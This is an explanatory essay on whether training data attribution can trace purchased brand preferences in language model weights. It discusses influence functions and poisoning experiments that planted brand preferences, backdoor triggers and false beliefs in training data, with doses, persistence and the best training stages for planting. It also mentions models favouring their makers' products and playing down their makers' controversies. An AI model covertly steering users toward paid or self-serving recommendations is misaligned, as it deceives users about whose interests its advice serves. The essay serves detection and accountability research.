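# Can training data attribution detect purchased commercial influence inside model weights?

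## What purchased influence is and what attribution measures

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Its answers depend on its weights, billions of numbers set during training. Purchased influence is a change in a model's product or vendor preferences that someone paid the developer to make through training. Training data attribution methods estimate how much each training example contributed to something the model does. If a developer took money to make its model favour a brand, and did so by making certain text count for more in training, an investigator might be able to start from a suspicious recommendation and trace it back to that text.

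Whether that works depends on what the investigator has to prove and on what the methods compute. Suppose a shoe company called Tarrow pays the developer of a chatbot. The developer's training text already includes 5,000 favourable reviews of Tarrow shoes, and the developer makes each one count ten times. Some months later, when people ask about running shoes, the chatbot recommends Tarrow more often than it otherwise would have. No advertisement appears next to the answer, and the prompt contains no instruction about Tarrow.

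### Where the money can act

Tarrow paid to influence the model's weights, but could have bought influence in two other places. Discussions of "ads in chatbots" tend to treat all three as the same.

The most familiar form of purchased influence is a labelled advertisement beside the answer. Wu and Bao (2025), in *Advertising in AI systems*, call this a static advertisement. Every viewer sees the same content, and the answer does not change. The advertisement is visible on the screen, so finding it requires no special method.

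A sponsor can also pay to put text into the model's context, which is everything the model reads before it answers, including the user's question, the developer's standing instructions, retrieved web pages, and the results of outside tools. Wu and Bao imagine a user who asks for the best running shoes under $100 and a new company that pays to have its product discussed among the established brands. Qiu and Mei (2026), in *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention*, describe how this could work in a system that looks up documents before answering. The ads sit in the same index as ordinary documents, and the advertiser's bid raises their relevance score, so the payment changes which documents the model reads, but the answer looks unsponsored to the user.

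Some tools already put ads in a model's context. *Ads for Agents* (Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues, 2026) surveyed servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a standard way for AI agents to call outside tools. Of 101,363 public servers, 579 showed evidence of advertising and 226 returned ads in the results that go into the model's context. Only 9.3% of the ads carried an explicit sponsored label. That label is also text in the context, so whether the user sees it depends on what the model writes.

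Users can sometimes undo a sponsor's influence when it comes through the context. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) reran four earlier experiments on sponsored recommendations with twelve models. A user prompt of thirty tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one) removed the sponsored-recommendation effect on every model tested, but it did not work for harmful sponsored products. An investigator can do even better by deleting the sponsored text and asking the question again.

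A purchased preference in the weights has no separate part to delete. Every conversation starts from the same weights, as does every product that another company builds on them. Training data attribution is relevant only to this kind of purchase, because the other two don't change the training data.

Sponsored text in a chatbot's context does not change the model's weights at first, but it may do so later. Developers use people's reactions to a chatbot's answers to train the model further, and Wu and Bao warn that if some of those answers contained sponsored content, the model may "forget" that it was sponsored and keep the bias. The sponsored text would then have created a preference in the weights, even though no one had paid to put one there.

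### The public record in late 2026

The chatbot advertising that companies acknowledge is labelled. When OpenAI announced a first American test on 9 February 2026, in *Testing ads in ChatGPT*, it said that ads "do not influence the answers ChatGPT gives you" and would be labelled and visually separate from the answer. By 21 October, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*, ads were available in 89 countries and more than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns. OpenAI has also begun testing conversations with a business's own agent, which open after the user clicks an ad, according to its *Reimagining advertising with AI*. Microsoft and Google also sell ads around their AI answers, as Qiu and Mei record, and in some markets Google places ads within its AI Overviews.

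EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) describes an advertising system whose services, models and code are separate from whatever writes ChatGPT's answers. In that system, a language model reads the conversation and nominates candidate ads, and an auction sets placement and price. Communicate Online's *ChatGPT’s first Ads reveal who is seeing them* reports on an outside study of the visible separation, which found early ads "clearly separated from the LLM's response text".

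All of this is fairly good evidence about labelled ads, but it has almost no bearing on Tarrow. A developer could keep its ad system completely separate from the model that writes the answers and still have counted the Tarrow reviews ten times when it trained that model. OpenAI's best-known sentence is about ads, and a payment for extra weight in training is arguably not an ad. OpenAI's wider promise, that answers remain "independent and unbiased", would cover such a payment.

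Anthropic's wording is broader from the start. *Claude is a space to think*, published in February 2026, promises no sponsored links, no responses "influenced by advertisers" and no product placements that users did not ask for. The natural reading rules out a trained preference as well as a banner ad. The company adds that it would explain its reasons if it had to revisit the policy. The accounts were still consistent with the pledge in October, when Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*, found revenue from metered use and subscriptions and no ad tier or sponsored answers. Such pledges are statements of intent, though a regulator might be able to act on them, and neither company has published anything that would let an outsider check the training data against them.

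The closest thing to a report of the Tarrow arrangement came in December 2025, when the technology news outlet The Information wrote that OpenAI was weighing several ad formats and that its models "could prioritize sponsored content to ensure it shows up in ChatGPT responses", as quoted in Search Engine Roundtable's *ChatGPT Ads May Prioritize Sponsored Content In AI Responses* (2025). The Decoder's *OpenAI may embed sponsored content directly into ChatGPT responses* gives the example of a question about mascara that brings up an ad for Sephora. The marketing blog Stan Ventures relays from the same report that employees discussed ways to "tweak AI models" for this purpose.

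That last phrase suggests training, but it could also mean placing sponsored text in the model's context. The second reading fits much better with SiliconANGLE (2025), which described one of the ideas as letting companies pay "to be prompted within the chatbot's decision-making logic". The staff also discussed a notice telling users that results included sponsored ones. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company was exploring what ads could look like and that any approach would respect users' trust. About six weeks later, OpenAI launched labelled ads. The report is evidence that people inside a leading developer considered paid preference in answers, but not that anyone trained it into a model.

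Nobody appears to have publicly documented a case of purchased influence in a model's weights, but that doesn't show there are none. Qiu and Mei's survey of six major AI products, current to May 2026, found no disclosed system for selling places inside generated text, but it relied on the companies' own documentation, where a secret deal would be unlikely to appear. A deal like Tarrow's would also leave no label or odd instruction for a user to find.

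### Influence as a difference between two probabilities

"The model favours Tarrow" could mean many things, so a definition is useful. Qiu and Mei take commercial influence to be a causal effect, the shift in what a system produces that serves an identifiable commercial interest, measured against what it would have produced without the intervention:

ATE(π; u, c) = P(x | do(π), u, c) − P(x | do(∅), u, c)

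Here x is the product, u is the user's preferences, and c is the situation, such as the conversation so far. π is the intervention, such as placing an ad, adding a document to the context, or counting some reviews ten times. P is the probability that the system recommends x, or that the user selects it. The "do" notation comes from causal statistics and means that someone made the change, rather than observing systems where it happened to be present. ATE stands for "average treatment effect", a term also used in drug trials. If the chatbot recommends Tarrow in 26% of relevant conversations, and would have done so in 20% without the deal, the influence is 0.06.

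The baseline, the term after the minus sign, can be hard to measure. For sponsored text in the context, measuring it only requires removing the text and running the same model again. For Tarrow, the baseline is the model the developer would have trained if it had counted the reviews once, and that model does not exist. Someone can train it, which is called counterfactual retraining, or estimate its behavior without training it, as most attribution methods try to do. Comparing the chatbot with a rival company's model is easier than either, but the two will differ in many ways unrelated to shoes.

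Qiu and Mei also separate commercial influence by who is behind it. In *paid advertising*, an outside party pays the platform. In *platform self-preferencing*, the platform favours its own products without outside payment. In *third-party adversarial steering*, outsiders exploit prompts, retrieved documents or product descriptions without the platform's cooperation. Purchased influence, as defined here, is paid advertising that works through training. The effects of all three can look much the same from outside, but Qiu and Mei match paid influence with disclosure, self-preferencing with antitrust enforcement, and outside steering with platform security. An investigator who finds a real tilt towards Tarrow but misjudges its source would choose the wrong remedy, and might accuse a platform of selling influence when outsiders had manipulated it.

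### How training could carry a purchase

Developers train a modern assistant in stages, and purchased influence could enter at any of them. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the model learns to predict text from a huge corpus of web pages, books and code. Post-training then turns the model into an assistant. It usually includes supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example answers. It may also include direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses pairs of answers to raise the probability of the one marked better relative to the other.

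The developer used pretraining text to promote Tarrow. It could also have slipped a few hundred example answers recommending Tarrow into the fine-tuning data, or arranged DPO pairs so that the preferred answer usually mentioned Tarrow. Post-training uses far less data than pretraining, so each example can have a larger effect.

Upweighting means making some training examples count for more than others. A developer can put ten copies of a review in the corpus, draw the review ten times as often when assembling training batches, or multiply the review's loss by ten. (The loss is the number that training is meant to reduce. For pretraining text, it measures how badly the model predicts the text.) The three methods are, on average, nearly equivalent mathematically, but the first leaves traces in the corpus, the second in the sampling settings, and the third in the training code.

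Upweighting is legitimate in itself, and every developer does it because some text is better. In 2020, OpenAI trained GPT-3 on more than three passes through Wikipedia but less than half of the filtered web crawl. If Tarrow's reviews had appeared in a well-edited running magazine, the developer might have given them extra weight without anyone there having heard of Tarrow.

Researchers look at a model's probabilities to see whether extra weight has had an effect. A model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. This product quickly becomes tiny, so researchers add the logarithms of the token probabilities instead. The sum is the answer's log-probability, which is never above zero and is closer to zero for more likely answers. Brand preference can then be measured as the log-probability of recommending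 Tarrow minus that of recommending a comparable rival in the same sentence.

Log-probabilities are also more sensitive than counts of recommendations. Raising Tarrow from 20% to 26% raises its log-probability by about 0.26. The same rise in log-probability takes a brand that the model recommends once in a thousand conversations to 1.3 in a thousand. Noticing that difference by counting would require roughly a hundred thousand answers from each model, while someone who could read the probabilities might see it at once.

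### The influence function

Statisticians developed influence functions in the 1970s to study how much a single observation can change an estimate. In a language model, they estimate how the probability of an answer would change if one training example had counted slightly more or less. Their appeal is that they require no retraining.

Write θ for the model's weights and L(z, θ) for the loss on a training example z. Training looks for the θ that makes the average loss over all N examples as small as possible. At such a minimum the slope of the average loss is zero in every direction. Now give one example, say a Tarrow review, a little extra weight ε. The minimum moves, because the review pulls the weights towards values that predict it better while all the other examples pull back. To a first approximation the weights shift by

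Δθ ≈ −ε H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

Let f(θ) be the thing the investigator cares about, here the log-probability that the chatbot recommends Tarrow when asked about running shoes. The shift in the weights changes f, and the rate of change per unit of extra weight is the influence of the review:

influence of z on f = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

The term on the left, ∇f(θ), is the query gradient. It has one entry for each weight in the model, giving how fast the log-probability of the Tarrow answer would rise if that weight increased slightly. Together, the entries give a direction to move the weights that makes the Tarrow answer more likely.

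On the right, ∇L(z, θ) is the training-example gradient, the same kind of list for the review. Moving the weights in this direction makes the model predict the review worse. Training moves them in the opposite direction, which is why the formula has a minus sign.

The Hessian, H, is a square table of second derivatives that describes how the average loss curves around the trained weights. In some directions the loss rises steeply, because much of the training data depends on the weights staying where they are. In others it is nearly flat. Multiplying by the inverse, H⁻¹, shrinks the steep directions and amplifies the flat ones. A review will therefore hardly change the model if it pushes on something that millions of other documents hold in place, but it can change the model a good deal if little else in the corpus touches the same thing. An obscure brand should therefore be cheaper to promote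 than a famous one.

An example has a large positive influence when learning it shifts the weights in a direction that makes the Tarrow answer more likely, and when the rest of the data does little to counteract that shift. A negative score means the example made the answer less likely.

An example with invented numbers connects this to the definition of influence. Suppose the corpus holds 100 million documents, so that one extra copy of a document adds a weight of one hundred-millionth. Nine extra copies of each of 5,000 reviews then add a total weight of 0.00045. If the average review has an influence of 580 per unit of weight, the log-probability of the Tarrow answer rises by 580 × 0.00045, or about 0.26, raising the recommendation rate from 20% to 26%.

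The formula assumes that training reached a minimum, but developers usually stop training large models well before that. It is exact only for very small changes in how much the training data counts, and counting some of it ten times may not be a small change. For a model with a billion parameters, the Hessian would have a billion billion entries, so researchers approximate it.

A less obvious limit matters more for Tarrow. The number 580 is an effect *per unit of weight*, so the investigator has to find out from somewhere else how much weight the reviews actually had, which was 0.00045. Someone who computed influence scores on a copy of the corpus that contained each review once would see 5,000 influential reviews and no sign of the multiplier. The multiplier may even lower the reviews' scores a little. As a model learns to predict a document well, the gradient of its loss on that document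 tends to shrink, and the influence score shrinks with it. The documents that the developer weighted most heavily could then score lower per copy than documents that the model saw once.

### What an accusation would have to establish

To say that Tarrow bought its place in the model is to claim four separate things:

1. The model has the preference.
2. Particular training data caused it.
3. The developer gave that data more weight than ordinary curation would have given it.
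4. Someone paid for the extra weight.

Attribution bears directly only on the claim about cause.

A model's preference is sometimes easy to establish. *Corporate Loyalty* (2026) compared how favourably each company's models treated news stories about their own maker and about other companies, and found that some models play down their creators' controversies. A preference is harder to establish when the right standard of comparison is unclear. A neutral model would recommend better shoes more often, so a high rate for Tarrow does not by itself show a tilt. The buyer also doesn't have to pay for mentions of its brand. Qiu and Mei give the example of a dominant treadmill maker that pays for advice to invest in "a good treadmill". The maker profits from the whole category, and a test that counts brand mentions would not detect the influence.

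Attribution can in principle pick out the 5,000 reviews that caused the preference from 100 million documents, which would greatly narrow an investigation. But the same reviews would rank highest if Tarrow paid the developer, if Tarrow's marketing department flooded the web with reviews and the developer collected them unknowingly, if the developer owns Tarrow, or if runners liked the shoes and said so. Even a perfect attribution method would return the same list in each case, because the same documents caused the same preference.

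The Tarrow deal differs from the other stories in the extra weight and the reason for it. To show extra weight, an investigator needs to know how often the model was trained on the reviews and how often it was trained on comparable text about other shoes, since a multiplier of ten means little if every shoe review on the same site had it. Even a clear anomaly might have an innocent explanation, such as a filter that failed to remove duplicates.

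Payment is even further from what a gradient can measure, and financial ties between companies are rarely simple. Wu and Bao raise the possibility that scientific publishers could pay to have AI research assistants favour their journals, which could look a lot like an ordinary content licence. Rijo points out that Google and Amazon, which run two of the world's largest advertising businesses, supply Anthropic with computing power, own stakes in it and resell its models. These commercial relationships are open and are not evidence of a hidden deal. But because such ties exist, an investigator who found both an unexplained multiplier and a payment from the favoured company would still need a contract, an internal message or a witness to connect the two.

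## Experiments that planted a brand preference in pretraining data

Two research groups have run experiments that resemble the Tarrow deal. Each added text favouring one brand over a rival to a pretraining corpus, trained language models on it, and compared them with similar models trained without that text. Both groups were studying sabotage by outsiders, but the results also apply to a developer working for a sponsor, because the text has the same effect on the weights no matter who added it.

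### The first experiment, from 2024

Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, pretrained models at five sizes, from 604 million to 7 billion parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights). Each model trained on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of which came from planted text. In one version of the experiment, the planted text promoted one brand over a competitor in each of 50 pairs, including Pfizer and Moderna, Fitbit and Garmin, and Netflix and Amazon Prime Video. The researchers picked the favoured brand in each pair at random. They also planted 50 false factual comparisons, such as that Mont Blanc is taller than Mount Everest.

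For each pair, Zhang and colleagues had another model write 50 questions with answers. They added 40 to the corpus as short dialogues in which a user asks which brand is better at something and the assistant names the favoured one. They used the other ten as a test. For each test question, they compared the probabilities of two answers that differ only in the order of the brands, such as "HP makes more ink-efficient printers than Epson" and the same sentence with the names swapped. The model counts as preferring HP if it gives the first sentence the higher probability.

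The researchers then turned the models into assistants, using SFT on general and safety dialogues followed by DPO on the same datasets. None of that data promoted the planted brands, yet the assistants still favoured them more than before the planting. The paper shows the increases in a bar chart without exact values, on a scale that ends at 25 percentage points, so the shift after SFT and DPO was smaller than that. An appendix chart of the underlying preference rates ends at 80%, so the models still favoured the other brand fairly often.

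Planted text made up 0.1% of the corpus, which the 50 product pairs and 50 falsehoods appear to have shared. That would leave about a million tokens for each pair, or 0.001% of the corpus. Each pair had only 40 short dialogues, so the model must have seen each dialogue several hundred times. Zhang and colleagues had in effect upweighted a small set of favourable texts, which is what Tarrow paid for.

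The experiment did not measure how strong the preference was before post-training. The paper includes one sample in which the 7-billion-parameter model, fresh from pretraining, recommends HP over Epson for high-volume printing, but one sample can't show how often the model does this. The experiment therefore shows that a brand preference can survive post-training, but not how much of it was lost.

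### Three brand pairs at three doses

Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) measured both points in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*. They reused three of the earlier pairs, favouring Citroën over Renault, Boeing over Airbus and Pfizer over Moderna, and trained separate models for each pair. The models ranged from 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters, and planted text made up 0.001%, 0.01% or 0.1% of the training tokens. They scored preference on 20 held-out questions per pair, swapping the brand names as Zhang and colleagues had. They tested each model straight after pretraining (the base model) and again after SFT on data with no planted text.

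The table shows Graf and colleagues' results as the shift in percentage points from a clean model of the same size, averaged over the three brand pairs.

| Parameters | Base, 0.001% | Base, 0.01% | Base, 0.1% | SFT, 0.001% | SFT, 0.01% | SFT, 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65M | +3.0 | +9.5 | +18.6 | +1.8 | +5.5 | +7.4 |
| 150M | +4.7 | +16.0 | +20.1 | +3.1 | +5.3 | +5.6 |
| 260M | +6.5 | +15.1 | +19.6 | +4.2 | +2.9 | +4.9 |
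| 709M | +11.1 | +17.6 | +20.7 | +1.5 | +2.7 | +0.9 |
| 1.3B | +11.2 | +18.7 | +19.0 | +2.3 | +3.3 | +2.6 |

The clean base models chose the favoured brand 52% to 55% of the time, close to chance. At the highest dose, those pretrained on the planted data chose it 72% to 74% of the time. SFT then removed most of this increase, especially in the larger models. At the highest dose, the smallest model kept about 40% of its increase and the two largest kept less than 15%.

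In a corpus of a trillion tokens, the three doses would be 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion tokens. If Tarrow's 5,000 reviews average 200 tokens each, counting them ten times makes 10 million tokens, the lowest dose.

Each run used only 40 planted dialogues, so a higher dose meant repeating the same text more often. That makes the experiment a fairly direct test of a multiplier. In the largest base model, raising the dose from 0.001% to 0.01%, the tenfold increase that Tarrow bought, added 7.5 points to the preference. The next tenfold increase added 0.3 points. After SFT, the same two steps changed the preference by +1.0 and −0.7 points, which is too little to interpret because each figure is based on 60 questions.

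Both studies tested conditions that favour the sponsor. The planted dialogues state that one named brand is better than another, and the test questions have the same form. A real shoe review might praise the cushioning without mentioning a competitor. The test questions also name both brands, while someone who asks a chatbot for running shoes usually names neither. Neither study measured how often the models mentioned the favoured brand unprompted, so a 19-point shift in a forced choice doesn't mean 19 more recommendations per hundred conversations.

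### Whether the share or the count matters

Sponsors and investigators would both like to know whether a fixed amount of text loses its effect as the corpus grows. The best-known evidence comes from Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They pretrained models from 600 million to 13 billion parameters on data that included documents meant to teach the model to produce gibberish whenever a trigger phrase appeared in the prompt. The largest model learned from more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Planting 100 documents did not work, but 250 worked at every model size. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and only 0.00016% for the largest.

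The fact that 250 documents can plant a trigger does not show that 250 documents can plant a brand preference. A trigger is a rare string, so almost nothing else in the corpus affects what the model learns to output after it. Ordinary text about running shoes is plentiful and pulls the weights in many directions, which makes it harder for a few documents to shift them. The Hessian in the influence formula describes this resistance. A brand preference also has to show up in answers to ordinary questions, whereas a trigger only has to work when somebody types it.

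Even so, the results from Graf and colleagues suggest that the number of planted tokens matters more than their share of the training data for brand preferences too, at least in base models. They trained every model on about 40 tokens per parameter, so the same percentage meant more planted text for a larger model. About 260,000 planted tokens moved the 65-million-parameter model by 9.5 points. About 280,000 moved the 709-million-parameter model by 11.1 points, though they made up a tenth of the share of its training data. With ten times as much planted text, the two models moved by 18.6 and 17.6 points. The effect then levels off, with 52 million planted tokens moving the largest model by only 19.0 points.

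If this pattern held in a trillion-token corpus, roughly 3 million tokens, or 0.0003% of the total, would take a base model's preference most of the way to its maximum. That is a long extrapolation from models this small, but it suggests that a multiplier's effect depends on how much favourable text the corpus already holds. A famous brand might gain almost nothing from having its reviews counted ten times. An investigator who started from the model's answers would then find no change to trace, even though someone had paid for the multiplier and it had been applied.

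The effect of planted text also depends on how much other text contradicts it. In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2026) continued pretraining finished models on text about a few dozen well-known facts, and varied how much of it was false. The models preferred the false answer 5% to 9% of the time when a tenth of the text was false, 27% to 33% when half was false, and more than 55% in every model when nine-tenths or more was false. The models began with firm answers about these facts, such as the capital of France. Graf's clean models had almost no preference between Citroën and Renault, so the planted text had a much weaker preference to overcome.

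### Why the two studies differ on persistence

Zhang and colleagues concluded that a planted preference persists through post-training, while Graf and colleagues found that most of it disappears. They disagree partly because Zhang and colleagues called an effect persistent if they could measure it in the finished assistant. The 2.6 points left in Graf's largest model might also count as persistent by that standard. Zhang's earlier paper has no base-model figure, so its models may also have lost most of their preference.

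Dose is an unlikely explanation, because each brand pair in the 2024 experiment received about 0.001% of the corpus, also the lowest dose Graf and colleagues tried. Size doesn't explain much either, because the model sizes in the two experiments overlap between about 600 million and 1.3 billion parameters. If anything, DPO should have had the opposite effect, since only Zhang and colleagues used it and it gave their models a further round of training without planted text.

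The post-training data is a better candidate. Zhang and colleagues used OpenAssistant, a collection of general conversations, and safety dialogues from an older preference dataset. Graf and colleagues made two passes through the chat and safety parts of Dolci, a newer collection made for the Olmo family of open models. A dataset with more questions that resemble brand comparisons, or more answers that weigh both sides, could erase more of a planted preference. Putting one group's models through the other group's post-training would settle the question, but nobody has done this.

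The measurement may also exaggerate the fading. Graf and colleagues questioned each base model in the same format as its planted text, but questioned each finished assistant in an ordinary chat format. Some of the drop may therefore come from the change in format rather than from forgetting. The change can't explain all of it, because it applied to models of every size and the smaller ones kept much more of their preference.

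### The stage a sponsor would choose

If Tarrow could choose where in training its reviews went, the fading in Graf's models suggests it should put them late, so that less training on other text follows. Other experiments found similar fading. *Studying how models learn*, from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), describes work in which researchers inserted new facts into the training data of Ai2's Olmo model about every hundred steps. The model's confidence in a fact jumped when the fact appeared, faded as training continued on other text, and jumped again at the next appearance. Souly and colleagues taught a 6.9-billion-parameter model to switch from English to German at a trigger, and the behaviour weakened slowly over at least 1,700 further steps of training on clean text.

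Planting documents late in pretraining can also be very effective. A model card hosted by FriendliAI describes a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model whose makers continued its pretraining on about 160 million tokens, 4.9% of them planted. They planted 8,000 documents for each of two false beliefs, including that cakes should bake at 450°F. The model expressed the two beliefs 65% and 82.5% of the time, up from 5% before. The planted share was much higher than in any of the brand experiments, and no post-training followed, so the result mainly shows that a small corpus added late can have a strong effect.

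Post-training comes later still and uses far less data, and the evidence on dose there is mixed. When Souly and colleagues repeated their trigger experiment during fine-tuning, the number of planted examples again mattered more than their share of the data. In *Phantom Transfer* (2026), a broad shift in sentiment towards a chosen subject, which is closer to a brand preference than a trigger is, depended on the share. *PoisonBench* (2024) tested triggers planted in preference pairs, the kind of data that DPO uses, and the effect also grew with the planted share. If brand preferences behave the same way, a sponsor would need a noticeable share of the post-training data, but in a small dataset that can still be a modest number of examples. Some brand preferences also seem to arise at DPO when nobody is known to have paid for them.

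Zhang and colleagues thought post-training was a less practical target than pretraining, because companies often check post-training data by hand. Those checks could stop a saboteur, but they are little obstacle to Tarrow, whose partner is the company doing the checking. The developer might still prefer pretraining because it makes the influence easier to hide. A few thousand extra-weighted reviews are easier to explain in a corpus of billions of documents than in a curated set of example answers.

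This mostly helps investigators, because fine-tuning, where a purchase probably works best, also has the fewest examples to search and is harder for outsiders to reach. Graf and colleagues found that outsiders can get text into web corpora, so favourable text in the pretraining data does not show that the developer wanted it there. The same text in the fine-tuning data would point more strongly to the developer or one of its contractors.

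### The planted models as a test for attribution

Attribution methods are hard to check on commercial models because nobody knows which documents caused a model's behaviour. The brand experiments avoid this problem because the researchers know which dialogues they planted and what share of the corpus those dialogues made up. At each model size, they also trained a matching model without the planted dialogues, which gives them a baseline that an investigator of Tarrow would lack.

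Graf's models could be used to test attribution methods in several ways. The simplest test is to rank training documents by how much they made the base model favour Citroën, and check whether the 40 planted dialogues rank highest. This would be too easy by itself, because a keyword search for "Citroën" and "Renault" would also find them.

The finished assistants make a better test. In the largest one, SFT has removed nearly all of the preference, but the planted dialogues are still the most relevant text in the corpus. An attribution method that measures cause should therefore score them much lower for the assistant's answers than for the base model's. If it scores them equally high for both, it is probably matching topics.

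The three doses would also test the weakness that matters most for Tarrow, which is that an influence score measures the effect per unit of weight and doesn't include the multiplier. Here the multiplier is known to be ten or a hundred, and the planted dialogues come from the same small pool at every dose, so an investigator could see whether the scores stay level or fall as the repetitions increase. Multiplying each score by the known weight should then predict the measured shift. That prediction would probably fail at the highest dose, where the real effect has levelled off but a formula for small changes would keep predicting larger shifts.

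No published work appears to have run training data attribution on either set of models. The closest tests used other kinds of planted data. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) scored attribution methods on fine-tuned models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, with planted examples of harmful answers, triggers and contaminated knowledge. The Olmo model with the cake belief was built to test attribution methods. In *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, Rosser and Lee tried several methods on Olmo's fine-tuning data to trace habits such as bold formatting and presenting both sides of an issue. None of these behaviours is a preference between two comparable brands. Such a preference is a modest tilt, and much of the corpus may discuss both brands.

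The 2024 models may be hard to obtain. Zhang and colleagues planned to release 105 checkpoints (saved copies of the weights), covering every size and training stage. Their code repository, Facebook Research's *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, includes scripts to recreate the planted data and repeat the training, but its instructions don't mention checkpoints. Facebook Research archived the repository in February 2026. Repeating Graf's experiment looks more practical. Its code is public, and the largest model takes about nine hours to pretrain on four nodes of H100 processors.

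## Brand preferences that appear without any known payment

Graf and colleagues could measure the effect of planted text because their clean models had almost no preference between Citroën and Renault. Finished commercial assistants, however, have strong brand preferences that nobody is known to have paid for, and they share many of them with competitors' models. Training can also produce such preferences from data that hardly mentions the brands. Anyone investigating Tarrow would have to distinguish a purchased preference from these.

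### Naming a brand and recommending one

The most detailed evidence comes from *How Language Models Learn Taste* (Parikh, 2026). In the autumn of 2026, Parikh asked 102 models short questions about 42 product categories. For running shoes, for example, separate questions asked the model to name a brand, choose one, and recommend one. In a longer, two-turn version, the model recommended brands and then had to say which one it would pick. Parikh checked whether the most common answer to each question across all the models matched the brand they most often named, and recorded how often each model stuck to the brand it had named itself.

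| What the model had to do | Answers matching its own named brand | Categories, out of 42, where the most common brand changed |
|---|---|---|
| Name a brand | 89% | 0 |
| Choose a brand | 73% | 6 |
| Recommend a brand | 57% | 16 |
| Recommend several, then pick one | 31% | 26 |

The models name Nike but pick Brooks. They also pick Firefox over Chrome, Signal over WhatsApp, and Singapore Airlines over Delta. In most of these categories, they name the market leader but pick a smaller brand with a specialist following.

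When the models switch from the market leader, they mostly switch to the same alternative. The most common brand made up 76% of the answers to the naming question and still made up 60% to 69% of the answers to the others. The switch appeared at all 12 developers with at least three models in the study. Chance is unlikely to explain this, because when Parikh split the naming answers into two halves, both had the same most common brand in every category.

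The leading brand appeared in 83% of the models' lists of recommendations, often in first place. But when it was on the list, the models picked it only 37% of the time, compared with 30% for a random draw from the list. The models also don't seem to get the alternative from the web. In a spot check, Claude Opus 5.5 had web search available for all 42 categories and never used it, yet it still chose an alternative to the named brand in 25 of the 26 categories where the other models did.

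To buy this result, Brooks would have needed deals with nearly every major developer, and so would the makers of two dozen other products. Nothing suggests that any of these companies made such deals. Models also agree on things that no company sells. Parikh (2026), in *The One-Word Census*, asked 105 models to "pick a word", and they chose "serendipity" 46% of the time. In 28 of that study's 96 categories, one answer made up at least 80% of responses. A strong preference shared by many developers' models is therefore not evidence of payment. It is even slight evidence against a private deal with one developer, because such a deal would normally affect only that developer's models.

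AI assistants were the one clear exception to the agreement. When Parikh asked for one, Anthropic's models recommended Claude in 92% of answers, and other developers' models recommended it in 15%. Qiu and Mei would call this self-preferencing, although it may not be deliberate, since developers train their assistants to know their own names. The favouritism did not extend to other products. Google's models recommended Google's search engine and Chrome less often than other developers' models did.

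### The training stage where the pick changes

Commercial developers rarely release intermediate versions of their models, so Parikh used three open models from Ai2: Olmo 3 7B, Olmo 3.1 32B and Tulu 3 8B. Each has separate public checkpoints from the end of pretraining, SFT, DPO and a final stage of reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for succeeding at tasks.

These checkpoints are awkward to compare because a model fresh from pretraining continues text and does not reliably answer questions. Parikh therefore gave every checkpoint the same three brands: the one the 102 models name, the one they pick, and a third that they also recommend. The prompt asked which brand the model would pick and began the reply with "I'd pick". Parikh then read the probability the model gave to each brand as the next words, without sampling any answers.

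The score is the picked brand's share of the combined probability a model gives the picked and named brands. In a hypothetical example, if a model gave Brooks a probability of 0.3 and Nike 0.2, Brooks's score would be 0.3 out of 0.5, or 60%. Parikh averaged the scores over the 26 categories where the picked and named brands differ, and over both orders of the list, because pretrained models favour whichever brand comes first.

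Pretraining already links the recommended brand with advice, so the later preference has a basis before the model is trained as an assistant. The pretrained Tulu model completed "If you want a good web browser, I recommend" with Firefox in 13 of 20 samples, but it completed "A well-known web browser is" with Chrome in 10.

SFT left the fixed-list score close to where it had been. DPO then raised it in all three models:

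| Model | Change from SFT to DPO, percentage points | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | +24 | 16 to 33 |
| Tulu 3 8B | +11 | 6 to 16 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | +16 | 7 to 25 |

Reinforcement learning changed little after that. These shifts are comparable to the 19-point shift that the highest dose of planted text caused in Graf's largest model before SFT. The two scores measure slightly different things, but an ordinary DPO stage with no sponsor can change a model's brand preferences as much as planting text deliberately can.

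The effect does not depend on Parikh's choice of lists. On lists that the models had written after SFT, the rise at DPO was 14, 9 and 14 points. The timing is less certain for Olmo 3 7B, because its probabilities changed at DPO without much effect on the answers a user would have read. When Parikh sampled answers from that model, the picked brand's share rose only from 34% to 36% at DPO, then to 42% after reinforcement learning.

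### Preference data with almost no brands in it

Ai2 also publishes its training data, so Parikh could look for the examples that had taught the models to prefer Brooks or Firefox. Parikh searched for requests that mention one of the 26 categories and a word such as "recommend" or "best", and recorded the first brand in each answer. Among the 260,000 pairs of answers in Olmo 3's DPO data, the search found the model's preferred brand in three of the better answers and one of the worse answers.

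Four mentions spread over 26 categories cannot plausibly have produced a 24-point shift, which rules out the obvious explanation. The search could still have missed indirect associations, such as general praise for small specialist companies.

DPO also changed choices that have nothing to do with brands. When choosing a sauce, Olmo 3 7B gave pesto a 5% chance after pretraining, 27% after SFT and 67% after DPO, while ketchup fell from 72% to 6%. The model seems to have learned a general idea of what a good answer sounds like, which it applies to both shoes and sauces, more than preferences for particular products.

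Parikh suspects that the brand preferences come from the models that judge answers. For Tulu 3, OpenAI's GPT-4o rated answers from a pool of 22 models, and the top-rated answer became the preferred one. Parikh therefore found categories where GPT-4o and the pretrained Tulu model favour different brands, and put both brands on a list. DPO moved Tulu towards GPT-4o's brand by 8 points, with a 90% interval of 2 to 14.

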